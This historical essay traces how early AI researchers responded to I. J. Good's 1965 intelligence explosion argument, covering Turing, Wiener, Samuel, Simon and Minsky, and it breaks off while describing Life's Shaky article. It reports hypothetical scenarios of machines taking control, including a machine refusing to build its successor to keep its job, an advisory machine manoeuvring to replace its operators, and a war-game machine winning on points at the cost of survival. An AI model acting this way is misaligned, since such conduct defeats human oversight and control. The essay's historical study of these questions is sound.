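# How AI's pioneers responded to I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine argument, 1965 to 1979

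## Good's argument and the four researchers

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that the first such machine could design better machines than its makers could, that those machines could design better ones again, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The term artificial intelligence (AI) was then about ten years old. The field's leaders included the Americans Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, and Donald Michie in Britain. All four thought machines could in time match people at intellectual work, but they differed in how much they said about what would come after that and in whether they did anything about it.

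### The four claims

Good had been a codebreaker during the war, and by 1964 he worked at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Berkshire. He drafted the 1965 text in April 1963, out of talks he had given in the United States, and amended it slightly a year later. The passage on the explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning. It runs together four claims that a reader can accept or reject separately:

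1. Machines can surpass people. Engineers can build a machine that beats the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of the things such a machine will then do better, since design is itself an intellectual activity.
3. Improvement will therefore run away. Each machine can design a better successor, and people drop out of the process.
4. People keep control only if the machine is docile. The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

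Claim 2 follows almost directly from the definition. Claim 1 needs an argument, and Good's best one concerned the step from an ordinary mind to an extraordinary one. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would not be worth the money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He took Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people could completely overlook the intelligence explosion.

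Good had described the same step at greater length in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution spent billions of years on the human baby and only the last million or so on its human form, so he reckoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby's intelligence at many times the expense, and a baby Newton's for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The argument assumes that what took evolution longest will also be hardest for engineers, and the only reason Good gave for this was that a small brain handicaps a lizard.

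Claim 3 is the weakest part of the argument. In 1965 Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not estimate how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each round of design would take. The rise would level off if improvements became harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them. Good had already considered a possible limit in a note to the 1962 essay, where he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have organisational problems it could not overcome, as firms and countries can when they grow too large. If machine intelligence did have a ceiling, he wrote, people would have to be satisfied with machines that were merely very useful for storing and finding information, and any explosion in science would have to come from specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that there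 was no such ceiling. An editor of the volume added in square brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

Good also took up an objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered, in both 1962 and 1965, that the machine could improve itself instead by acquiring new equipment. This defends claim 3 against the objection but makes claim 4 look weaker, since a machine that protects its own position does not seem docile.

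Good's idea of docility changed from text to text. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), he said that the machines might bring Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings". This left the choice of aim to the builders. In 1962 he wanted the machines properly "motivated", and thought that sooner or later there should be only one, under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. The 1965 paper, more oddly, requires the machine itself to tell people how to control it. By 1970 he had turned to the obvious fallback of cutting off the power, but pointed out that a machine that gives advice could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Luke Muehlhauser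 quotes the passage in his timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

Even so, Good did not oppose the machine. His 1965 text opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", which people who quote the explosion paragraph almost always leave out, according to a Gizmodo article. Good also cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He suggested that the machine would be worth a million Keyneses, but admitted that "the sign is uncertain".

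Most of Good's 1965 text, which runs to more than fifty pages, sets out a theory of how groups of nerve cells store and recall meanings, with a good deal of probability theory, rather than the argument about ultraintelligent machines. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel and perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. By his own account in 1959, most work in the field was instead on programs for ordinary computers that played chess or proved theorems.

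Good suspected that no artificial brain would be much use until it came near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many. He still saw value in simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers, saying in 1959 that it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The people who wrote such programs did not usually describe their work this way.

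### Good's dates

The vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of how soon machines might match people, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making body. Good gave such an estimate four times.

| Year of the text | What Good forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ |
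| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine and an intelligence explosion | More probable than not within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Counted from the lecture of December 1958, Good's first forecast gives a range from about 1972 to about 1988, centred on the end of 1978. His 1962 guess repeats that central date without the range. In 1959 he had also attached a condition: the twenty years applied only if somebody built the machine within the next century, which he called only "odds on". By 1970 the central date had moved sixteen years later while only about twelve had passed, so the machine was now twenty-four years off instead of twenty. This is a modest slip for a forecaster of that period. The change in 1965 may be more telling, when he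 replaced a single year with a probability covering thirty-five years.

His cost estimates rose as well. In 1959 he suggested that the machine that could start the process would cost about 100 million dollars. In 1962 he put the figure at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, or about 500 million, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way. He based this on the human cortex having ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches, but added that he might have overestimated because electronic parts would run about a million times faster than neurons. In 1965 he estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or 100 million pounds, and thought even that would be hard to raise "without first building the machine".

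### Turing's broadcast and the science fiction remark

Right after the sentence about docility, Good wrote that it was "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". The point was indeed rare, but a few people had come close to making it. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. He said that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His example came from a novel, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, which rather supports Good's remark that the idea appeared mostly in science fiction.

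Turing's version agrees with claim 1 and reaches something like claim 3 by a different argument. In the passage, machines pull ahead because they don't die and can learn from each other, not because they design other machines. Turing was also blunter than Good about control and didn't include a proviso about docility.

John von Neumann, the mathematician who did much to shape the modern computer, came closer to describing the mechanism. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes a 1949 lecture in which von Neumann described a critical size of complexity. An automaton below that size can build only simpler automata, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Good traced his idea of an explosive development in science to a book review he published in 1951. It is hard to say who got the idea from whom, and the circle was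 small. The regular panellists on the Manchester programme included Max Newman, who had led the codebreaking group in which both Good and Michie served.

### Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and Michie

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. He studied how people in organisations make decisions before he turned to computers, and he and Allen Newell wrote some of the first programs meant to solve problems the way people do. He was the first of the four to make bold public forecasts, starting in 1957.

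Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a mathematician by training, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he and McCarthy started an artificial intelligence group at the end of the 1950s. In his 1962 essay, Good recommended Minsky's survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, as excellent.

John McCarthy (1927–2011), also a mathematician, gave the field its name for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. He later moved to Stanford and founded its artificial intelligence project in 1963. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that the project's aim was "building a fully intelligent machine in a decade", which he said was plausible at the time.

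Donald Michie (1923–2007) is the one with a personal tie to Good. He went to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, as a teenager in 1942, and Newman recruited him for the attack on the German ciphers codenamed "Fish". According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie*, he and Good radically changed the scope and powers of the new electronic machines that led to the special-purpose computer Colossus. Rosamund Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, calls Good Michie's "best friend" in those years. Michie also played chess with Turing once a week in a pub near Bletchley. His son, in *What did you do during the war?*, says that neither man played well and that they met to discuss whether they could build a machine that would learn as it played.

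After the war Michie trained in anatomy and physiology and then became a geneticist. He moved to Edinburgh in 1958 as a lecturer in surgical science, and by 1967 he chaired a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception there. He preferred "machine intelligence" as the name for the field. The British Library's *Biology in machine intelligence* credits him with establishing AI research in Britain almost single-handedly. Good cited Michie's early work on learning programs in 1962.

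### What counts as a response

A researcher might do four things with an argument like Good's, and they are easily confused. One is to cite him, as Michie did in 1972 when he put the 1965 text on the reading list for a meeting about the social effects of machine intelligence. The citation shows little more than that Michie knew the text, particularly since most of it is about nerve cells. Powell notes that Good's chapter touched only briefly on social questions and suggests that Michie favoured work by friends and colleagues when he drew up the list.

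A researcher might also say the same thing as Good independently, as Minsky did in a 1966 passage about programs that improve themselves. Someone who states claims 2 and 3 in his own words presumably believes them, whether or not he had read Good's chapter. Independence is hard to establish, however, because a researcher could have met these ideas through Turing, von Neumann or the talks Good gave in America before he published. We can safely conclude only that the writer did not rest his case on Good.

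To answer Good, a researcher has to take up one of his claims and give a reason to accept it, reject it or put it off. Much of what looks like an answer addresses a related question instead. When McCarthy said in 1972 that it was "too early to speculate", he was objecting to the timing of the discussion, and his objection could hold even if all four claims were true. Similarly, a poll on when machines will reach the level of an adult human being bears on the approach to claim 1 but not on the runaway.

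The last possibility is to act on the claim by calling people together, spending money, changing a research programme, or working on how to make a machine docile. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Acting is the most demanding of the four responses, and claim 4 is the reason for it. A researcher who held only the first three claims could reasonably carry on as before, or even hurry, given Good's opening sentence about survival. But if control depends on the machine's docility, somebody has to work out how to make a machine docile before the first one is running.

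## Simon and Samuel on machines as tools, 1957 to 1965

Arthur Samuel and Herbert Simon both saw the computer as a tool that would remain one however capable it became. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, argued in *Science* in 1960 that a machine can only carry out the intentions of the people who program it. His position was roughly that machines were already docile, so nobody would have to work on making them so. Simon reached a similar view from economics. He expected machines to be able to do any human work within about twenty years, and he thought organisations would then choose between people and machines on cost, as they did with other equipment.

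### Wiener's warning

Samuel was replying to Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* began as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed it in May 1960. Wiener disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought people who held this belief also assumed that they could intervene to change a machine's policy at any time, and so dismissed the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

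Wiener's main evidence was the checkers program that Samuel had written at IBM. The simplest game-playing programs give fixed weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, then pick the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews the record of past games and adopts new weights that fit the wins better than the losses. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of learning, a checkers program was markedly better than its programmer, though still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy at every stage. He concluded that such machines were no longer under the "completely effective control" of their makers.

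A programmer who loses to a computer at checkers can still switch it off, so losing does not by itself show a loss of control. Wiener further argued that people might learn too late that they needed to intervene. People control a machine through feedback, by watching what it does, judging whether they like it, and correcting it. This takes information as well as the power to act. He compared people without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he lacks signals from his muscles and tendons about his position. When a machine works out its own policy, its designer loses sight of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. If it also runs faster than people can follow, they may not know that they should turn it off until too late. Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand everything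 the machine did, but possibly only years or generations later.

Wiener gave two examples in which a machine follows its instructions and still causes a disaster. In one, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, because it makes a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the other, a learning machine decides when to launch a nuclear war. Its builders can't train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so they train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

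Wiener said that the trouble arises even when machines do not surpass human intelligence, since they already act faster and more precisely than people. He therefore reached something like Good's fourth claim, that people keep control only under certain conditions, without relying on the other three. His warning would stand even if no intelligence explosion came. He was also more careful than Good about dates. Friends who worked on chess programs expected master play in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make his own forecast because he was no chess expert.

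Wiener considered much more capable machines in a passage about slavery. A master wants his slave to be intelligent, so that he can help, and also subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener wrote that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and that as machines came to operate at a higher level, Butler's catastrophe of machine dominance would come nearer. This argument directly challenges Good's later hope for a machine that is both ultraintelligent and docile. But the analogy is incomplete, because a slave has wishes of his own before anybody buys him, and Wiener did not show that a machine would have any.

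### Samuel's reply

*Science* printed Samuel's refutation on 16 September 1960. In the extract on Today in Science History's page about him, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" and that it has no will. He argued that, malfunctions aside, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines do.

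This restates almost word for word the belief that Wiener had set out to overturn. Samuel had good grounds for it, since he had written the checkers program himself. The program could beat him, but it did so by adjusting weights according to his procedure, and it never pursued a goal he had not given it. His argument is a strong answer to the analogy with slavery.

Samuel's argument is a weak answer to the bottle factory example. The owner intends the machine to make as many bottles as possible, the machine adopts that intention, and he still goes bankrupt. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" make the problem worse. A program set to maximise output might, for example, adopt the aim of keeping the production line running whatever the consequences. That aim would follow from the owner's instruction by the programmer's rules, though the owner might never have thought of it or wanted it. Samuel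 could trace every such aim back to a person, but that doesn't mean anyone would foresee it in time to prevent the damage.

If Samuel was right, a machine's docility depends on careful instruction. Good had treated docility this way in his 1958 lecture at IBM, where Samuel worked, but it is unclear whether Samuel heard the lecture.

Samuel still held his view two decades later. In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani some comments on Wiener's 1952 paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Wiener had written there that the dangers of the machine were those of our own stupidities in material form, not of an independent will, which was very close to what Samuel would argue in 1960. Samuel (1981) called the paper level-headed and complained that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought Wiener had been calm in 1952 because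 Wiener believed computers would always be far inferior to the brain. Samuel conceded that chips with a million components had greatly narrowed the gap, and he expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. Even so, he considered the point about will "still valid", so in his view a machine's ability had no bearing on whether people could control it.

He also accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. Wiener would probably have agreed that people were to blame. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that there was definitely such a danger and that it was essentially "intellectual laziness". The two men disagreed about whether the failing was serious enough to worry about.

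The journalist Gilbert Burck gave business readers a version of Samuel's reassuring argument in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (*Fortune*, October 1964). He explained that a computer can compare, assess and choose, but that its conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and the program. This is true of every program, including those whose conclusions nobody can work out beforehand.

Simon could not easily have used Samuel's argument, because it depends on a difference between human will and mechanism. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, the economist Richard Langlois (2002) describes Simon as a champion of the view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, in people as much as in computers. Simon also expected science to produce, in much less than twenty-five years, a tested theory of how human thought interacts with emotions, attitudes and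 values. In holding these views, he accepted the alternative that Samuel thought absurd, so he needed another reason to think that machines would remain instruments.

### Simon's forecasts of 1957 and 1960

In 1957 Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell, which *Operations Research* published early the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes its best-known passage. Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that their abilities would grow until, in a "visible future", the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive" with that of the human mind. He gave no date for this. He did predict that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess prediction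 took forty years to come true. Muehlhauser finds the general forecast unclear but concludes from the ten-year predictions that Simon probably had the next few decades in mind.

Minsky believed that Simon shared his optimism about machines surpassing people in general intelligence, but Simon's word "coextensive" describes machines matching people. Simon also did not treat the arrival of thinking machines as a turning point. He announced in 1957 that they had already arrived, and *Will AI Succeed?* quotes him in 1995 as still holding that computers had been thinking for 35 years. If thinking machines appeared in the 1950s and ordinary life went on, a more capable one may not seem alarming.

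In 1960, Simon made his most famous forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People usually quote it alone, as an example of early overconfidence. Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, in which Simon explains which jobs people will still have in twenty years. Simon introduces the forecast with the word "technologically" and begins the next sentence with "economically". He wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough and irregular surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services where people need to meet face to face. They would spend somewhat less time on an organisation's daily work and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did it.

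Simon gave the analysis at greater length in another essay of the same year, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* The editors, marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school, had asked him to look ahead to 1985. He predicted that organisations would be able to replace people in every function well before then. He would be surprised if computers did not match the brain's capacity for solving problems and handling information within ten years, though he expected machines to take much longer to match human eyes, hands and legs. But he wrote that a forecast of what machines could do "says nothing of how we shall use them".

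*What have computers to do with management?* (1959), from the American research institute RAND, makes the same separation. Once programmers have solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer depends less on feasibility than on economic and other consequences. Automation was then extending to tasks that included routine engineering design and problems that call for discovery. Good's argument depends on design, so anyone who accepted this list was already close to his second claim, that machines will come to do the designing.

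### Comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo developed the principle of comparative advantage in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. It holds that each party should do the work at which it is relatively better, even if one of them is better at everything. In Simon's example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, so the proportion of bookkeepers among employees will fall and the proportion of stenographers will rise.

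To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose that in one hour a machine can make 100 decisions or 20 repairs, and a person can make 10 decisions or 5 repairs.

| | Decisions per hour | Repairs per hour | Decisions given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The machine is ten times better than the person at decisions and four times better at repairs. But in the time each takes to do one repair, the machine could make five decisions and the person only two. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in repairs.

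Suppose a firm with one machine and one employee needs five repairs every hour. If the machine does them, it spends a quarter of an hour on repairs and makes 75 decisions in the remaining time. The employee adds 10, for a total of 85. If the employee does the repairs instead, the machine makes 100 decisions. The firm gets 15 more decisions an hour by giving the repairs to the employee, even though the employee is slower.

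The result holds even if the machine is good at everything. If engineers made it ten times better at repairs, so that it could do 200 an hour, it would give up only half a decision for each repair, and the person's comparative advantage would shift to decisions. Unless the two ratios are equal, the person is always relatively better at some task. So Simon could accept Good's first claim, that machines will outdo people at every intellectual activity, and still expect people to have work.

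Langlois thinks that the 1960 essay has held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known forecasts about AI. In it, Simon saw two ways to make a mechanism work in a changeable world: build it to adapt, or simplify its surroundings. Langlois illustrates the second with the American railways. Explorers crossed the continent on foot, and railway companies later laid track so that a fast but inflexible machine could make the journey. He expects it to remain worthwhile to build narrow machines and have people deal with whatever does not fit them. This describes much of industrial history, but it assumes that people will be the ones who adapt the surroundings to the machines. An ultraintelligent machine, by Good's definition, would be better than people at planning those changes.

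### When machine time stops being scarce

The example yields 15 extra decisions because the machine's time is limited. An hour of the employee's work frees a quarter of an hour of machine time, so the firm will pay him at most what that quarter of an hour costs. If the machine costs 40 dollars an hour to run, the firm will pay him up to 10 dollars an hour. If the cost falls to 4 dollars, the limit is 1 dollar, and at 40 cents it is 10 cents. The table has not changed, and he still has the comparative advantage in repairs, but he can no longer live on his wage. If the firm has a second machine that stands idle for fifteen minutes in the hour, he adds nothing, because that machine can do the repairs without giving up any decisions.

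Good expected machine time to become cheap in this way, since each machine would design a more economical successor. Each round would lower the cost of machine work, and so lower what a person could charge for saving it. In a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good concluded that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and that "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". He seems to have thought of this as a release from labour, but the same process would drive the wage of the employee in the example towards zero.

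A defender of Simon could reply that machines need materials and power, so their time would never be quite free, and that people's wants might grow as fast as the machines' output. People might also own the machines and live on the proceeds. These are reasonable points about whether people would starve, but they don't show that comparative advantage will keep people in paid work.

Simon's economic argument also leaves out control. In his essay's example, computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. He expected the firm to have the computers choose the investments while the executives handled the grievances. Everyone in this firm has a job, but the machines decide where the money goes. Even if the argument succeeds completely, it answers the fear of unemployment but not the possibility of machines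 taking control of human affairs.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider treated the period in which computers were instruments as a stage that could end, whereas Simon's principle of comparative advantage set no time limit. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. This left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

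### Simon after 1960

Simon returned to the subject in his book *The Shape of Automation*, which the economist Robert Heilbroner reviewed in March 1966. *Automation Anxiety* (2013), a post on the blog A Technology Job Is No Excuse, quotes Heilbroner's main objection. Simon had predicted an average family income of 28,000 dollars soon after the year 2000. Heilbroner pointed out that at Simon's assumed growth rate of three per cent a year, the average would reach 112,000 dollars by 2045 and double again over the next two decades. He argued that people would surely stop wanting more long before then, and there would not be enough work to go round.

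Simon's reply appeared in The New York Review of Books on 26 May 1966. He wrote that unemployment was below four per cent after half a century of rapid technical progress, which showed that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He trusted people to find sensible ways of spending 112,000 dollars. He was concerned with his own generation and his children's, which he said would face problems of scarcity. He argued that the "bogeyman of automation" used up worry that people should save for population, poverty, the bomb and their own neuroses.

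Simon's income figures show that he expected nothing like an intelligence explosion. In 1960 he forecast that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980. In the letter he put average family income at 14,000 dollars in 1986 and 28,000 in 2006, steady growth of about three and a half per cent a year. He thus expected the economy to grow at much its usual pace for a quarter of a century after machines reached human ability, whereas Good's third claim implies a sharp break in growth. Simon would be 64 in 1980, so he could not treat human-level machines as a matter for remote descendants, as he did Heilbroner's 112,000 dollars.

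In the spring of 1977 the editor of *Science*, Philip Abelson, gave a whole issue to what he called the electronics revolution, according to Physics Today's *The future of computational science* (2013). Simon's article in *Science* that year, *What Computers Mean for Man and Society*, discussed privacy, employment and "control", by which he meant the power that organisations and governments might gain over people through computers. He also considered how the existence of thinking machines would affect people's idea of themselves. He was not concerned with whether people could control the machines themselves, a question Wiener had raised in the same journal seventeen years earlier. The article later appeared in Pylyshyn and Bannon's anthology *Perspectives on the Computer Revolution*, where the section on society opens with Butler's chapter on the destruction of the machines in *Erewhon*.

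Simon does not cite Good in the 1966 letter or in the passages from 1957 and 1960 that Langlois, Muehlhauser and Conversable Economist quote, though he may have cited him elsewhere. In 1957 he could not have known Good's IBM lecture, which came a year later. By 1966 Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine was in print, and Simon was arguing about automation with an economist who feared that people would run out of things to buy.

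## Minsky on self-improving programs, 1961 to 1970

Simon expected machines to match people at every kind of work, but his forecasts did not cover what would happen if machines began to improve themselves. Marvin Minsky took up that question in *Scientific American* in September 1966, writing that programs with a real ability to improve themselves would start a "rapid evolutionary process", an idea very close to Good's intelligence explosion. He mentioned the problem of control there but did not pursue it. In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed far more alarming remarks to him. People remember these best, although Minsky protested that the magazine had misquoted him.

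### The 1961 discussion

In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". This went further than Simon, who spoke of machines matching people, but it was also more cautious, since Minsky said only that it might happen and allowed several decades for it. He was just as cautious in a survey of the field from about the same time, where he said that the world was on the threshold of an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate, but then said that he did not mean to guess about the future.

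Minsky's remarks that year about the IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s, help explain his later argument. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, had given a lecture on the limits of computers, and in the discussion, which Muehlhauser reproduces, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade him that he was too pessimistic. Minsky doubted that the 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but thought it possible with a larger memory. He was also willing to bet that, with the right program, it could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. A Samsung smartphone of 2015 does arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

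Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He added that people enjoy talking about the future because nobody can prove that something will not happen. He had told the audience that he was no expert on computers, but McCarthy and Minsky did not change his mind.

If Minsky was right about the 704, engineers already had nearly enough hardware and lacked only the program. This affects how fast a runaway could go, because a program that rewrites its own instructions can run the new version at once on the same computer, while somebody would have to pay for and build the successor that Good's machine designed.

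### The passage of 1966

Minsky's article in *Scientific American* described a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, another that solved algebra problems stated in English, a third that analysed pictures of scenes, and Samuel's checkers player. Minsky also considered what a program would need to improve itself. The magazine's editors reprinted this passage in September 2016 as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

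According to Minsky, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems, and some ability to recognise improvements, to improve itself substantially. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both. If it had a model of its own workings, it could apply its ordinary problem-solving ability to improving itself.

Samuel's program could recognise an improvement because every game of checkers has a result, but it could not change the procedure Samuel had written for adjusting its weights. Many hours of play therefore made it better at checkers without improving how it learned. Minsky had in mind a program that could also work on its learning procedure. Such a program would need a model of that procedure and a way to tell whether a change had made the program a better problem solver in general, which has no measure as simple as the number of games won.

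Minsky admitted that the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. "Not quite" was very optimistic, because a program adds little to the work of its programmers until it is about as good at programming as they are, and a program that plays checkers or solves algebra problems is far from that. Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. He wrote that as a machine improved both itself and its model of itself, people would begin to see in it everything they call consciousness, intuition and intelligence.

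Minsky plainly makes two of Good's four claims in the passage. His phrase "the presence on earth of intellectually superior beings" matches Good's claim that machines can surpass people, and his rapid evolutionary process matches Good's claim of runaway improvement. Good also claimed that machines would design better machines than people can, but Minsky described something slightly different, a program that works on itself. He therefore did not have to answer, as Good did, the objection that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement. Like Good, Minsky did not estimate the size or speed of the improvements, so he gave no more support for "rapid" than Good gave for "unquestionably".

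Good's remaining claim was that people keep control only if the machine is docile. Minsky covered the question of control in half a sentence, writing that "Whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines ..." human activities and aspirations would change utterly. He treated loss of control as a real possibility, but the passage doesn't discuss what might make a machine docile or who should work on the problem. He also left open whether people would want control, while Good in 1965 took it for granted that they would.

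Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had dealt with the same question more directly in 1963. He said the problem of what to do if machines became smarter than people and started to take over was "often discussed", which is hard to reconcile with Good's remark that people seldom raised it outside science fiction. Shannon thought that people would not face the problem for a long time, if ever, because existing machines had little intelligence and programs of any generality were difficult to write. Minsky could not put the question off in this way, because he thought that machines might overtake people within his lifetime.

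### Whether Minsky knew Good's argument

Minsky could have read Good before he wrote the article, since Good's essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence had appeared four years earlier and his 1965 chapter was also out. Good knew Minsky's work and recommended his survey in the 1962 essay. There is no similar evidence that Minsky knew Good's work. He does not name Good in the reprinted passage or in the 1961 and 1967 remarks that Muehlhauser quotes. These omissions are weak evidence that he had not read Good, because magazine articles carry few references and Minsky may have cited Good elsewhere.

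Minsky had been interested in self-improving machines for at least ten years by then. He was one of the four main organisers of the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Their proposal, which *Symbols versus Cybernetics* quotes, listed machines that "improve themselves" among its aims, along with machines that use language and form concepts. The workshop was two years before Good's lecture at IBM, but the organisers' aim does not imply that they expected runaway improvement.

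Minsky's remark in the 1966 passage that existing programs could improve only simpler programs is closer to von Neumann's account of automata below the critical size than to Good's argument. Von Neumann's lectures on the subject did not appear as a book until 1966, so if Minsky knew the idea, he probably learned of it some other way.

The simplest explanation is that Minsky reached the idea through his own work on programs, perhaps influenced by von Neumann. He could also have heard Good's version secondhand, since Good had given talks in the United States before 1963. Minsky remained interested in the subject and later wrote the afterword to *True Names*, a story by Vernor Vinge, who helped revive the argument.

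### The forecast of 1967

Minsky made his best-known signed forecast early in a 1967 textbook on the theory of computation. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". As evidence he pointed to what he called "the beginnings", machines that could play games, learn to play them, and handle abstract mathematics and sentences in ordinary language.

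People usually quote only the part of Minsky's 1967 forecast about solving the problem of artificial intelligence. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) shortens it this way. The cut makes the forecast sound a little bolder than it was, because the full sentence leaves a few compartments of intellect to people. The forecast was still badly wrong. A generation from 1967 ends in the 1990s, and by 1982 Minsky was calling the AI problem one of the hardest science had ever undertaken.

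The forecast is about how much of the human intellect machines would cover. It does not mention machines that surpass people or improve themselves. But if machines could do most intellectual work by the 1990s, they could presumably write programs, and the rapid evolutionary process described in the previous year's article should begin at about the same time. Minsky did not draw this conclusion in either passage. The date, runaway self-improvement and the danger first appeared together in remarks that *Life* attributed to him.

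### The *Life* article

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) appeared in the 20 November 1970 issue of *Life*, one of the most popular magazines in the United States. The journalist Brad Darrach described a visit to the Stanford Research Institute in California, where a team was building a mobile robot. Darrach reported that when a scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform, the robot rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looked in at each open door, and found the platform in the fourth room. It could not climb up, so it pushed a ramp into place, drove up it and nudged the block off.

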